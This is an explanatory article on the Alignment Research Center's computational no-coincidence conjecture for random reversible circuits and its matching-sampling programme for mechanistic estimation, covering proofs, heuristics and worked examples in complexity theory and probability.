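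Gay and colleagues instead rely on a 2005 conjecture by Hoory and others. Under this conjecture, any permutation built by composing random reversible gates is pseudorandom if it is approximately 4-wise independent with an error of at most about e^(−N). The evidence is that all known efficient attacks on block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, fail once 4-wise independence holds. A proof by He and O'Donnell shows that certain reversible circuits of polynomial size are secure against all polynomial-time attacks if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist. However, the proof covers only circuits with a deliberately designed structure, so it does not settle the question for circuits whose gates are all random.

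The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports a conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom at depth Õ(n), while Wu gives a depth of at least order √n. Both can be right because they are about different wirings. The first depth matches the theorem for wires on a line with k = 4, and the second matches the theorem for a square grid, up to logarithmic factors. Neither is about the random wiring that ARC uses.

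ARC and Wu also state the no-coincidence conjecture for circuits of different depths. ARC suggests n² layers and Wu uses n, but both say the exact distribution probably doesn't matter if the circuits are deep enough. The theorem for randomly placed gates allows a rough comparison. With k = 4, reaching an error of e^(−N) takes about N² gates, up to logarithmic factors. Wu's circuits have n² gates, which is borderline, while ARC's have n³, which is well above the threshold when n is large, so ARC's version is the safer choice.

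Even if random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, treating them as random permutations is still an approximation. Pseudorandomness limits what an algorithm can learn by running the circuit, but ARC's verifier also reads the list of gates. Pseudorandomness also doesn't determine how many circuits have ARC's property, because the property depends on 2^(2n) inputs and no known fast algorithm can check it.

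### Counting triangles

Before turning to circuits, ARC's researchers proved a version of the no-coincidence principle in a simpler setting, that of random graphs with three groups of n vertices. Each possible edge between two different groups is present with probability p, about 1/√n. A triangle consists of one vertex from each group, with all three edges present.

There are n³ possible triangles, each present with probability p³, so the expected number is about n^1.5. The variance is also of order n^1.5, so the standard deviation is of order n^0.75. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least about n^(1.75 + ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0, which is about n^(1 + ε) standard deviations above the mean. If triangle counts followed a bell curve, the chance that any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs had so many would approach 0 as n grew.

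A polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles, so ARC required the verifier to run in time proportional to the length of the edge list. The researchers proved that such a verifier exists. With suitable advice, it accepts every sufficiently large graph with this many triangles, while the probability that some advice makes it accept a random graph approaches 0.

One proof represents the edges between each pair of groups as an n × n matrix of 0s and 1s. The number of triangles is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of the three matrices. Subtracting p from every entry of the first matrix leaves only departures from the expected density. In a random graph, this adjusted matrix lengthens any vector by a factor of at most about n^0.25. Unless the graph has unusually many edges or unusually uneven numbers of edges at its vertices, a standard inequality then limits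 the number of triangles to about n^1.75. A graph with many more triangles must therefore either have one of those irregularities, which the verifier can check by counting edges, or have an adjusted matrix that lengthens some vector far more than usual. The advice string can specify that vector, and the verifier can multiply the matrix by the vector in a single pass through the edges.

The principle holds here because the same few kinds of explanation work for every graph with too many triangles. The result is uninteresting as a test because it doesn't require finding a language for describing many different kinds of structure.

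Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents, so ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough either. Permanents are #P-hard to compute exactly, so a quantity can be very hard to calculate even when its surprising values have simple explanations.

### A checklist for choosing a distribution

These attempts suggest several requirements for a useful distribution of random circuits and the property to test on them:

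- Different inputs should continue to produce different values deep in the circuit. Calculating how d changes for the chosen gates is a quick way to detect a collapse, although a circuit can pass this check and still be far from random.
- The property should be so unlikely that we would not expect even one of the possible circuits to have it by luck. Wu makes this comparison for large reversible circuits, but it fails for small ones. With n = 10, ARC's distribution contains about 2^21,000 circuits, while a random permutation on 30 bits has the property with probability about 2^−1,477. Luck alone should therefore produce a huge number of circuits with the property, and these need not have any explanation. With n = 20, there are about 2^186,000 circuits and the probability is about 2^−1,500,000, so we would expect none.
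- A feasible number of runs should not distinguish circuits with the property from typical ones. Asking whether a reversible circuit leaves every input unchanged fails this test, because a single run would nearly always expose a random circuit.
- Circuits should be able to have the property for many different reasons. Otherwise, as with triangles, a verifier could succeed by checking for one familiar kind of structure.

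## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC chose random reversible circuits so that it could make a precise claim. The claim is that whenever such a circuit behaves in an extremely unlikely way, someone can point out structure in the circuit that explains the behavior. This adapts an informal principle that Timothy Gowers uses to explain how mathematicians form opinions about statements they cannot prove.

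### Gowers's principle

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, states the principle: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..."

One of Gowers's main examples is the number π. A number is normal if each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but nobody has even ruled out that all its digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits. Nearly every reason he can imagine would make the bias visible within the first million digits, but computers have found no sign of one in 62.8 trillion. He concludes that there is probably no such reason, and so π is probably normal.

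Gowers admits that the second step is less secure. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, and anyone who stopped after the twelve 9s would reasonably conclude that it was a whole number. Number theorists can explain the 9s by expanding the number as a series whose first two terms are 640320³ and 744, and whose other terms are all tiny. But the same explanation implies that the 9s stop. Hilton distinguishes more generally between inductive reasoning, which treats a pattern as evidence that the pattern will continue, and the no-coincidence principle, which implies only that the pattern has a reason. That reason may or may not predict that the pattern continues.

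An apparent coincidence can have a convincing explanation even without a proof. Every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. As we count up through the primes, the remainder-3 group leads nearly all the time, a phenomenon known as Chebyshev's bias. Wu notes that the remainder-1 group takes the lead only once in the first 10,000 primes. If primes fell into the two groups at random, the difference between the groups' sizes would behave like a random walk, and such a one-sided lead would have about a 1% chance of happening.

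The usual explanation starts from the fact that the square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Number theorists expect the two remainders to balance in a count that includes both the primes and their squares, with each square given a weight of one half. Since the squares all leave remainder 1, the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often to compensate. This argument is heuristic, and the Alignment Research Center notes that the known proofs depend on strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

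The principle does not imply that every truth has a reason. For example, Wu checked that the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones. There is probably no way to show this without a long calculation, but about half of all random sequences would do the same, so it needs no explanation. Gowers also restricts the principle to sufficiently natural statements, and much of his paper is about what makes a statement natural. Without such a restriction, anyone could create a coincidence by tailoring a statement to the facts. Hilton hopes to replace this subjective judgement with a count of the bits needed to specify the statement, as in surprise accounting.

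Some writers suspect that the principle is only an article of faith. *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation* (Baker, 2009) opens with the philosopher Michael Potter's remark that accidental mathematical truths repel anyone who believes in an ordered universe, but that this alone is no reason to reject them. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger compares his colleagues' faith in explanations to religious belief. He says this faith has led to a lot of deep mathematics but has also wasted a lot of time.

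### The conjecture clause by clause

The conjecture is about ARC's property P(C) for reversible circuits C with 3n wires. A circuit has this property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n = 1, a gate that flips the third bit has the property, because it turns every string ending in 0 into one ending in 1. A gate that swaps the second and third bits does not, because it sends 000 to itself.

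ARC conjectures that this property has a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- For every reversible circuit with the property, there is an advice string of length polynomial in the circuit's size that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

A single verifier V has to work for all circuits, but it only has to check the advice, not find it. ARC compares V to a proof checker, which can check proofs of very different theorems because they are all written in one formal language.

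The limits on length and time exclude exhaustive lists, which would otherwise always count as reasons. For n = 100, a list of the outputs for all 2^200 relevant inputs would prove that a circuit has the property, but nobody could write it down. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (DeDeo, 2024) makes a similar point about Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture failed for some thousand-digit number, a proof could go through every smaller prime, but it would be exponentially longer than the number, and mathematicians would not regard it as a good reason. ARC suspects that the advice can be much shorter than the no-coincidence conjecture allows, roughly as long as the description of the circuit.

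V must accept every circuit with the property, including one designed to hide its workings. It may also accept circuits without the property, provided that it rejects 99% of random circuits, whereas a proof checker must never accept a false theorem. Acceptance by V therefore means only that the circuit has some structure that could give it the property.

The choice of gates also matters, because a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros input to itself and so never has the property. If ARC had used only these gates, a verifier that rejected everything would have satisfied the conjecture. ARC's circuits avoid this because they draw from all the reversible three-bit gates.

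### Why the probability has to beat the number of circuits

To see how unlikely the property is, we can treat a random circuit as a random permutation of the 2^(3n) possible strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free. Each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2^−n, and so avoids doing so with probability 1 − 2^−n. If the outputs are independent, the probability that all of them avoid it is

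(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^−n × 2^(2n)) = e^(−2^n).

The approximation holds because 1 − x is very close to e^(−x) when x is small. A permutation never gives the same output twice, so the outputs are not quite independent, but an exact count changes the answer only by a factor of about 0.6.

A small probability is not enough, because some circuits would still have the property by chance alone if there were enough of them. For ARC's circuits of n³ gates, the table compares the base-2 logarithm of the number of circuits (middle column) with the surprise of the property, 2^n/ln 2 (last column), both in bits.

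| n | bits to specify a circuit | surprise of the property in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21,300 | 1,480 |
| 15 | 75,800 | 47,300 |
| 16 | 92,700 | 94,500 |
| 20 | 186,000 | 1,513,000 |

The surprise first exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the circuit at n = 16. The gap then widens very quickly, because the surprise doubles each time n increases by 1, while the description length grows only slightly faster than n³. For n = 20, the expected number of circuits that have the property by chance is about 2^(−1,327,000).

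Hilton calls a coincidence "outrageous" if its probability is far below 2^−k, where k is the number of bits of selection used to find it. There should be a reason for such a coincidence. Picking one circuit out of all those with n = 20 takes at most 186,000 bits of selection, far too few to account for 1.5 million bits of surprise. Hilton does not know whether Gowers meant quite the same thing.

The estimate e^(−2^n) is too low for random circuits because it treats the circuit as a random permutation and so ignores its structure. If the estimate were correct, no circuit would have the property for n = 20, and the conjecture would be trivially true. But some circuits do have it, such as one that negates every bit in its first layer and does nothing in the remaining layers. A random draw produces this circuit with probability of about 2^(−186,000), which is far greater than the estimate of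 2^(−1,513,000). ARC claims that whenever the estimate fails in this way, a short string can identify the structure responsible.

### What the verifier has to recognise

The circuit that negates every bit is an easy case because it turns n zeros at the end of the input into n ones. The advice could be the claim that the circuit always flips a particular one of the last n wires. This advice amounts to a proof, because V could check it by following that wire through the layers and confirming that no other wire affects it and that the number of flips is odd.

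A harder case is a circuit that leaves its first n wires alone, so that they neither change nor affect the other wires, and has no apparent structure on the remaining 2n. The 2^(2n) relevant inputs now fall into only 2^n distinct cases. The probability that none of these produces an output ending in n zeros is

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^n) ≈ 1/e,

or about 37%. For n = 20, noticing the unused wires reduces the remaining surprise from 1.5 million bits to about 1.4.

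About 37% of these circuits therefore have the property, for no reason beyond the unused wires. V has to accept all of them, but it has no evident way to distinguish them from the other 63% without trying a large share of the 2^n cases, so ARC concludes that V will have to accept some circuits that lack the property. The conjecture permits these mistakes because very few random circuits leave a third of their wires unused.

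V can also use much cruder signs of structure. Hilton suggests V could start by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit whose proportions are unusual. For example, one in eight reversible three-bit gates sends 000 to itself. A random circuit with a million gates should contain about 125,000 such gates, and the count will be off by more than 1,000 in only about 0.25% of random circuits. V could accept all of those without reading the advice and stay well below the 1% of random circuits it is allowed to accept. It would then need advice only for circuits whose proportions are not unusual.

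Neyman reports that ARC has looked at small reversible circuits drawn at random from those with the property, and that the structure responsible was obvious from looking at the circuit. He gives no sizes or counts, and acknowledges that larger circuits could be different. A random sample will also consist mostly of circuits with the simplest and most common kinds of structure. The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, so any counterexamples could be far too rare to appear in such a sample.

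### Why 99% and not 100%

The allowance for mistakes distinguishes the conjecture from the claim that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists reject. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. Deciding whether a circuit has ARC's property is in coNP, because any input that ends in n zeros and produces an output ending in n zeros certifies that the answer is no.

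ARC shows that this problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. The proof turns any ordinary circuit C with n input bits and one output bit into a circuit C′ with 3n wires, divided into three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z exactly when C(x) = 0. Applying C′ twice restores the original string, so C′ is reversible.

When z is all zeros, the input to C′ ends in n zeros, and the output ends in n zeros if C(x) = 1 and in n ones if C(x) = 0. A single x for which C returns 1 therefore makes P(C′) false, so P(C′) holds exactly when C is unsatisfiable, meaning that it never returns 1. ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" here. The argument needs "unsatisfiable" because deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is a standard coNP-complete problem.

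The remaining step is to build such a circuit from three-bit gates without adding wires. Only inputs with z all zeros matter, so the circuit can use z as working space. It writes the value of each gate of C into an unused bit of z, flips one more bit if the final value is 0, and then runs the calculation backwards to erase the gate values. When C(x) = 0, the last block then contains a single 1 instead of n of them, which also works. If z is too short, adding unused inputs to C lengthens all three blocks.

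*Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) proves that deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same function is also coNP-complete, even if the circuits consist only of Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third is 1.

If V never accepted a circuit that lacked the property, any advice string that made V accept would certify that the circuit had it. A coNP-complete problem would then be in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a verifier with no errors exists. Hilton, like most complexity theorists, believes the two classes are different, so ARC's case depends on requiring V to be right about only 99% of random circuits, not 100%. Nearly all random objects look random, and V is allowed to be wrong about the few that do not.

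If NP ≠ coNP, V must wrongly accept some C′ built from a satisfiable circuit C, since otherwise its acceptance of C′ would certify that C was unsatisfiable. These mistakes barely affect V's error rate on random circuits, because circuits like C′, which leave two thirds of their wires unchanged, make up a negligible share of them.

The 99% condition also assumes that the property is rare, since V has to accept every circuit that has it. An alternative version applies the condition only to random circuits that lack the property. Hilton considers the two versions equivalent if the share of circuits with the property tends to 0. He says that if the share did not tend to 0, the property would not be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

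### A comparison with random formulas

Wu compares the conjecture to one by Uriel Feige about random 3-CNF formulas. A formula with n variables and dn random clauses has on average 2^n × (7/8)^(dn) satisfying assignments. If d is above about 5.2, this average shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable. Feige conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can identify the great majority of them as unsatisfiable without ever calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, even if it may answer "don't know" for the others.

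In this setting, "don't know" corresponds to acceptance by V. The algorithm must give this answer for every exceptional formula and may also give it for a few typical ones. But Feige's algorithm receives no advice. Advice would make the task trivial, because a satisfying assignment proves that a formula is exceptional. ARC's exceptional circuits are much harder to certify, because they are exceptional in having no input of a certain kind, while a single such input proves that a circuit is typical. ARC's conjecture could therefore be true even if Feige is right, because its verifier receives advice.

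### Making the verifier stricter

The 99% figure is arbitrary. Neyman calls it a lazy way to state a bold conjecture without working out how the permitted error should depend on circuit size. He suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. He also suspects that the error could be any ε > 0 if V's running time or advice length may depend on ε.

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, de Bona shows how to make a verifier stricter under an additional assumption. De Bona uses the version of the conjecture in which V must reject 99% of the random circuits that lack the property. Call a circuit a false alarm if it lacks the property but some advice makes V accept it. The argument runs as follows:

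1. Two short strings can certify that a circuit is a false alarm: advice that makes V accept, and an input showing that the circuit lacks the property. Recognising false alarms is therefore a problem in NP.
2. Recognising circuits that lack the property is NP-complete. A polynomial-time translation f therefore exists that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) which lacks the property exactly when C is a false alarm.
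3. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own advice.
4. If C has the property, it is not a false alarm, so f(C) has the property too. V accepts both with suitable advice, and the new verifier still accepts every circuit that it has to accept.
5. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks the property, so V may reject it. Whenever it does, the new verifier avoids a mistake that V made.

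The additional assumption, which de Bona calls Reduction-Regularity, is that there is always a translation f for which V rejects f(C) for at least a fixed fraction δ of the false alarms. Each round then multiplies the share of false alarms by at most 1 − δ. If δ were 1/2, ten rounds would reduce the share from 1% to about 0.001%.

Every round also makes the verifier slower, because it has to run on a translated circuit that may be much larger than the original. Suppose translating a circuit of size s takes time s², and V's running time is at most s³. Each round doubles the exponent, so after ten rounds the bound is s^3072. The bound is still polynomial, but its exponent increases as the permitted error shrinks.

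The assumption is open to doubt because a translation tends to produce circuits of a special form. For example, the construction of C′ above always leaves the first two blocks of wires unchanged. A verifier that checks for structure might accept every circuit of this kind, and then δ would be 0 and the extra check would achieve nothing. De Bona recognises that false alarms might always translate into false alarms, but suggests that translating through another NP-complete problem first would probably remove the structure. Hilton says he does not currently see why the assumption should hold.

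Neyman points out that ARC's conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if a more efficient version of the argument made V's running time grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). For n = 20, an ε below 2^(−186,000) would rule out even one false alarm among all the circuits, and log₂(1/ε) would still be only about 186,000. The same would work for every n, which would give a polynomial-time verifier that made no mistakes. Neyman thinks it unlikely that anybody could show this equivalence so easily. Hilton finds the amplified version plausible if the running time may grow exponentially with 1/ε. He says that deriving this version without the extra assumption would not greatly reduce his confidence in the principle.

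### Is the conjecture true?

Neyman has discussed the conjecture with several professors of theoretical computer science, and he reports that many people in the field think it is false. De Bona is inclined to agree. The conjecture's resemblance to NP = coNP is an obvious reason for doubt, since every circuit with the property, however strange its structure, would need to have suitable advice.

DeDeo raises a related objection to Gowers's principle itself. If NP ≠ coNP, a great many true statements of propositional logic have shortest proofs that are longer than any polynomial in the length of the statement. Adding a few clever axioms does not eliminate them. If a good reason must be a short proof, it is puzzling that mathematicians so often find reasons for the surprising truths they encounter. One possible answer is that the principle is a useful rule of thumb but false in general. It would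 steer mathematicians away from truths they could never prove, so they would seldom notice its failures. This possibility weakens Gowers's appeal to mathematical experience, which is also a large part of ARC's case.

ARC takes DeDeo's other option, which is to allow good reasons that are not efficient proofs. Hilton stresses that a reason can be a heuristic argument, as with Chebyshev's bias, and that V does not have to interpret the advice as a proof. DeDeo worries that this would make the principle a poor guide for mathematicians, who have little use for a lemma they believe but cannot prove. This worry matters less for ARC, which does not need reasons for that purpose.

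The objection from long proofs also concerns truths in general, most of which are not surprising. Random 3-CNF formulas with enough clauses are nearly all unsatisfiable, and proofs of their unsatisfiability in resolution, a standard proof system, typically have exponential length. But Gowers's principle does not predict a short reason here, because such a formula is expected to be unsatisfiable. We can even turn the formula into a reversible circuit C′ that has ARC's property but may have no short proof of it. V can still accept C′ if given advice that two thirds of the wires never change and that the rest depend on a formula expected to have no solutions. A counterexample to the conjecture would have to be a hard circuit that also looks thoroughly random, and nobody has produced one.

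The conjecture might also be true for reasons unrelated to explanation. It requires V to separate two groups of circuits, but the advice need not describe any structure. A statistical test might separate them, much as running the circuit on random inputs did in ARC's first attempt. ARC accepts this and says it would revise the statement if somebody found such a test. It also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. A proof that V exists would therefore not settle whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation, unless it also showed how V used its advice.

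Such a proof may be impossible. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A proof would have to rule out that some enormous circuit has the property purely by chance. Such a coincidence is extremely unlikely, but that doesn't prove it never happens, and ARC expects that the axioms cannot rule it out.

Refuting the conjecture also looks very difficult. If NP = coNP, some verifier accepts exactly the circuits with the property, and it satisfies the conjecture as long as the property is rare. A refutation would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, and hence P ≠ NP, which is a well-known open problem.

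No one can refute the conjecture simply by exhibiting a family of circuits and proving that they all have the property but lack short advice. The proof that they have the property would be a finite text, and with minor changes it could serve as the advice for each circuit in the family. Neyman replies that this argument rules out only constructive refutations. Someone might still show that every possible verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which one.

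As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture, and ARC has not revised its statement of it. ARC was no longer working on it directly when it published the conjecture in 2025. It still considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

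## Random instances judged against sampling

In 2025, after publishing the no-coincidence conjecture, the Alignment Research Center turned to the goal of estimating a circuit's output from its structure as well as random sampling does. Its researchers already had several ways to make such estimates, but no standard for deciding when one was good enough. The new goal makes progress easier to measure, because researchers can check whether a method matches sampling by running an experiment or proving a theorem. The benchmark also has a practical use. A developer who wants to train a network to avoid catastrophes needs to know how often it would cause one, and if catastrophes are rare, finding out by sampling takes too many runs.

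### The matching sampling principle

Suppose that a function M has parameters θ, such as a network's weights or a circuit's list of gates, and we want its average output over random inputs x. If we run M on N random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The matching sampling principle uses ε² for 1/N. In its first version, it claims that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that for every θ there is an advice string π, no longer than a constant multiple of θ's length, for which three conditions hold at every tolerance ε:

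- G takes at most about as much time as 1/ε² runs of M.
- The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of M's output.
- G is mechanistic.

For example, if a circuit returns 1 on half of its inputs, its output has variance 1/4. With ε = 0.1, G may take as long as 100 runs of the circuit, and its squared error must be at most 0.0025, which corresponds to an error of 0.05.

Ordinary sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so the principle would be almost trivial without the third. The third condition is also the only informal one. One researcher at the Alignment Research Center describes it as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, "for any object". Without that last phrase, an estimator could meet the condition by deriving some complicated object from the network's weights and sampling from that object instead of from the network.

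ARC believes the principle because it thinks choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes a bold consequence for two chess-playing networks. If the principle is right, an algorithm could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies.

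### How the advice could contain the answer

The first version has a trivial solution. The advice π can contain the average output, and G can copy it. This meets the first two conditions perfectly but explains nothing.

To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center gives M a second input c, called the context. The advice has to be ready before anyone draws c at random, and G must then estimate the average output over x for that particular c. The second condition becomes

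E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs, and M(c, x) is the output with parameters θ.

For example, suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and 1,000 gates, and the first 30 bits are the context. There are about a billion contexts, each with its own average to estimate. Describing the circuit takes about 24,000 bits, and the advice π can be only a constant multiple of that length, so it can't hold a table of a billion answers. For G to do well on most contexts, π has to describe something about the circuit that is useful for all of them.

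The condition averages over contexts because the worst one could be impossibly hard. Suppose c is a computer program and M runs it on x. Some programs have very complicated structure, and advice written before anyone chose the program cannot include a description of that structure.

This solution works only if the answer varies with the context. If a circuit has nearly the same average output for every c, a single number in the advice is still enough. Only the informal requirement that G be mechanistic rules this out.

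### Structure and leftover randomness

The earlier circuit with 100 input bits shows how advice should work. Its average output is 0.49, while mean propagation gives 0.5. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference, because that many runs reduce its typical error to 0.005.

If the gap arises because gates reuse inputs, the advice can list the covariances to track, and the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

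If instead only ten input bits affect the output, the advice should include which ten, but not the 49%. That figure is leftover randomness, and the estimator has to find it by checking as many of the 1,024 possible cases as its allotted time permits and assigning 1/2 to the rest.

If the 1,024 outputs behave like fair coin tosses, we can calculate how this compares with sampling. After the estimator has checked m different cases, its error comes only from the 1,024 − m cases it hasn't checked, so its expected squared error is (1,024 − m)/(4 × 1,024²). A sampler that doesn't know which bits matter has an expected squared error of 1/(4m). The table gives the square roots of these values.

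| runs | typical error, mechanistic | typical error, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0148 | 0.0500 |
| 512 | 0.0110 | 0.0221 |
| 1,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0158 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.0156 |

The mechanistic estimator always does better, but at 512 runs its typical error is still half the sampler's. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. When leftover randomness dominates and there is time to check much but not all of it, even a perfect understanding of the structure gives only a modest advantage. ARC expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, which have more structure to use.

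A similar calculation applies when nobody knows of any structure. The Alignment Research Center considers the Liouville function, which is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. We can presume that the two values are equally common and that the values at different numbers are independent, so we estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2^30 as 0. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from 0, and a sampler would need around a billion runs to be as accurate.

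Testing m numbers improves the estimate only slightly, because a mechanistic estimator divides the sum of the results by 2^30, not by m. Its accuracy depends on the presumption of independence. Mathematicians have proved that the two values are equally common in the long run. They have not proved independence in the relevant sense, but it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. If independence turned out to be false, ARC would expect someone to be able to explain why, and the estimator could use that explanation as advice.

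### Random instances need no advice

ARC has solved the problem, or thinks it has, for several families of random functions. In all of them, the parameters θ are empty and the random formula or network is the context c. The advice must be ready before the context is drawn, so it cannot describe the particular formula or network, and the estimator receives none. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* says this is appropriate because a randomly initialised network has no structure that needs pointing out.

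These results therefore test the estimator, and provide no direct evidence about whether a short advice string can explain special structure. ARC compares them to the base case in a proof by induction. Every network is random before training, so a method that fails on random networks is unlikely to follow what training adds. Following those additions corresponds to the inductive step, which is harder and still has to be done.

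### Random CNF formulas

A k-CNF formula is like the earlier 3-CNF formulas, but with k variables in each clause. It is a Boolean circuit of depth two if gates can have any number of inputs and negations count as part of the inputs. This makes random k-CNF formulas the solved case closest to random circuits. The goal is to estimate the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula.

The estimator treats the formula as a product of clauses, each with the value 1 or 0, so the formula is true when the product is 1. Multiplying out the product would give the exact answer, but the number of terms grows exponentially. The estimator instead multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step, which makes it a deduction-projection estimator in Wu's sense.

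A small formula with two variables per clause shows the procedure. Suppose that the random draw gives

(x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z) AND (NOT y OR z).

We write each variable as +1 for true and −1 for false. The clause (x OR y) then equals 3/4 + x/4 + y/4 − xy/4, which is 0 when both variables are −1, and 1 otherwise. We keep only the constant and the single-variable terms.

1. For the first clause, we drop −xy/4, which leaves 3/4 + x/4 + y/4.
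2. The second clause is 3/4 − x/4 + z/4 + xz/4. We multiply this by the result of step 1, replace x² with 1 wherever it appears, and drop the terms with two or more variables. This leaves 1/2 + 3y/16 + z/4.
3. The third clause is 3/4 − y/4 + z/4 + yz/4. We need only the constant term of the final product, because every other term averages to 0 over all assignments. It is 3/8 − 3/64 + 1/16, or 25/64.

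The true fraction is 24/64, because the formula holds for three of the eight assignments. Treating the clauses as independent would give (3/4)³, or 27/64, so keeping one number per variable removes two thirds of the error. The remaining error comes from the term −xy/4 that we dropped in step 1. Keeping it would have raised the coefficient of y in step 2 from 3/16 to 1/4. If we had also kept products of two variables, the answer would have been exact.

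With n variables, there are roughly n^d/d! products of d variables, so the available time limits how many variables the retained terms can have. Dropping the longest products is sensible because the clauses still to come have uniformly random literals, which favour no particular variable or sign. All products of d variables are therefore equally likely to matter later. The product of the remaining clauses is between 0 and 1, so the average squares of its coefficients add up to at most 1. As d increases from a small value, more products share this total, and each one matters less.

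ARC calls the general version of this step mechanistic L² sketching. It represents the remaining product as a random vector and uses linear algebra to find the directions in which that vector tends to be large. The estimator keeps only the parts of its current description that lie in those directions. The largest direction it leaves out determines the maximum average squared error. The method only works on problems with enough symmetry to find the directions and calculate the projection quickly.

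For random 3-CNF formulas, ARC says its algorithm roughly matches or outperforms sampling, up to logarithmic factors in the running time. A second algorithm, based on simulated random walks, gives a similar result. It can handle products of other functions that each depend on only a few variables, with coefficients of any size as long as their signs are random. ARC has released its internal notes on both algorithms, but its summary includes no measured errors, so there is less evidence for these results than for those on neural networks.

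The benchmark is also easy to meet when a formula has few solutions. For formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three literals each, the average fraction of assignments that are solutions is (7/8)^400, or about 6 × 10^−24. With a million runs, sampling has an average squared error of about 6 × 10^−30, while an estimator that ignores the formula and always returns 0 has an average squared error below 10^−40. Matching sampling is therefore meaningful only when the number of runs is large enough for sampling to find some solutions.

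Rolvien, Zakharov and Zampetakis (2025) prove in *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited* that, below a certain ratio of clauses to variables, an expression from statistical physics gives the number of satisfying assignments of a typical random formula. ARC's problem is to estimate this number for one particular formula, which requires examining its clauses.

### Halfspaces

ARC first studied the matching sampling principle using a geometric problem. A vector v defines a halfspace, the set of points x whose dot product with v is at least 0. Given k random unit vectors in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all k halfspaces. Up to a change of sign, this is the probability that a one-layer ReLU network returns zero for every output.

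The halfspaces again form a product, in which each halfspace's factor is 1 if the point is inside it and 0 if the point is outside. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time, each time replacing the result with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. The maximum degree allowed is the largest d for which n^d is at most 1/ε².

With two halfspaces, we can compare this approximation to an exact formula. Suppose the two unit vectors have a dot product of 0.1, a typical size in 100 dimensions. Treating the halfspaces as independent gives a probability of 1/4. The best linear approximations add 0.1/(2π), which gives 0.265915. The exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(0.1)/(2π), or 0.265942. Sampling would need about 275 million runs for its typical error to be as small as the approximation's error. No simple formula exists for many halfspaces, so the estimator has to repeat the approximation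 for each halfspace.

Speed was the main difficulty. Finding the best polynomial by regression is straightforward, but it takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, while the benchmark allows only kn/ε². The Alignment Research Center reports that writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs, reduces the time to about k(log 1/ε)²/ε². This is within the limit unless ε is extremely small.

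The solution depends on the vectors having no preferred direction. ARC believes it can also handle distributions with one special direction, but it has no solution for vectors drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution or for vectors adjusted by a learning algorithm.

### Permanents

The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of n! products, one for each permutation, each with one entry from every row and column. Dividing it by n! gives the average product, which a sampler can estimate by drawing random permutations.

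ARC initially listed matrices with random entries of +1 and −1 among its solved cases, but now describes this case as trivial. Each product is +1 or −1, and any two different products are uncorrelated over random matrices, so the average of all n! products has an expected square of 1/n!. For n = 20, always returning 0 is more accurate than sampling until the sampler has made about 2.4 × 10^18 runs.

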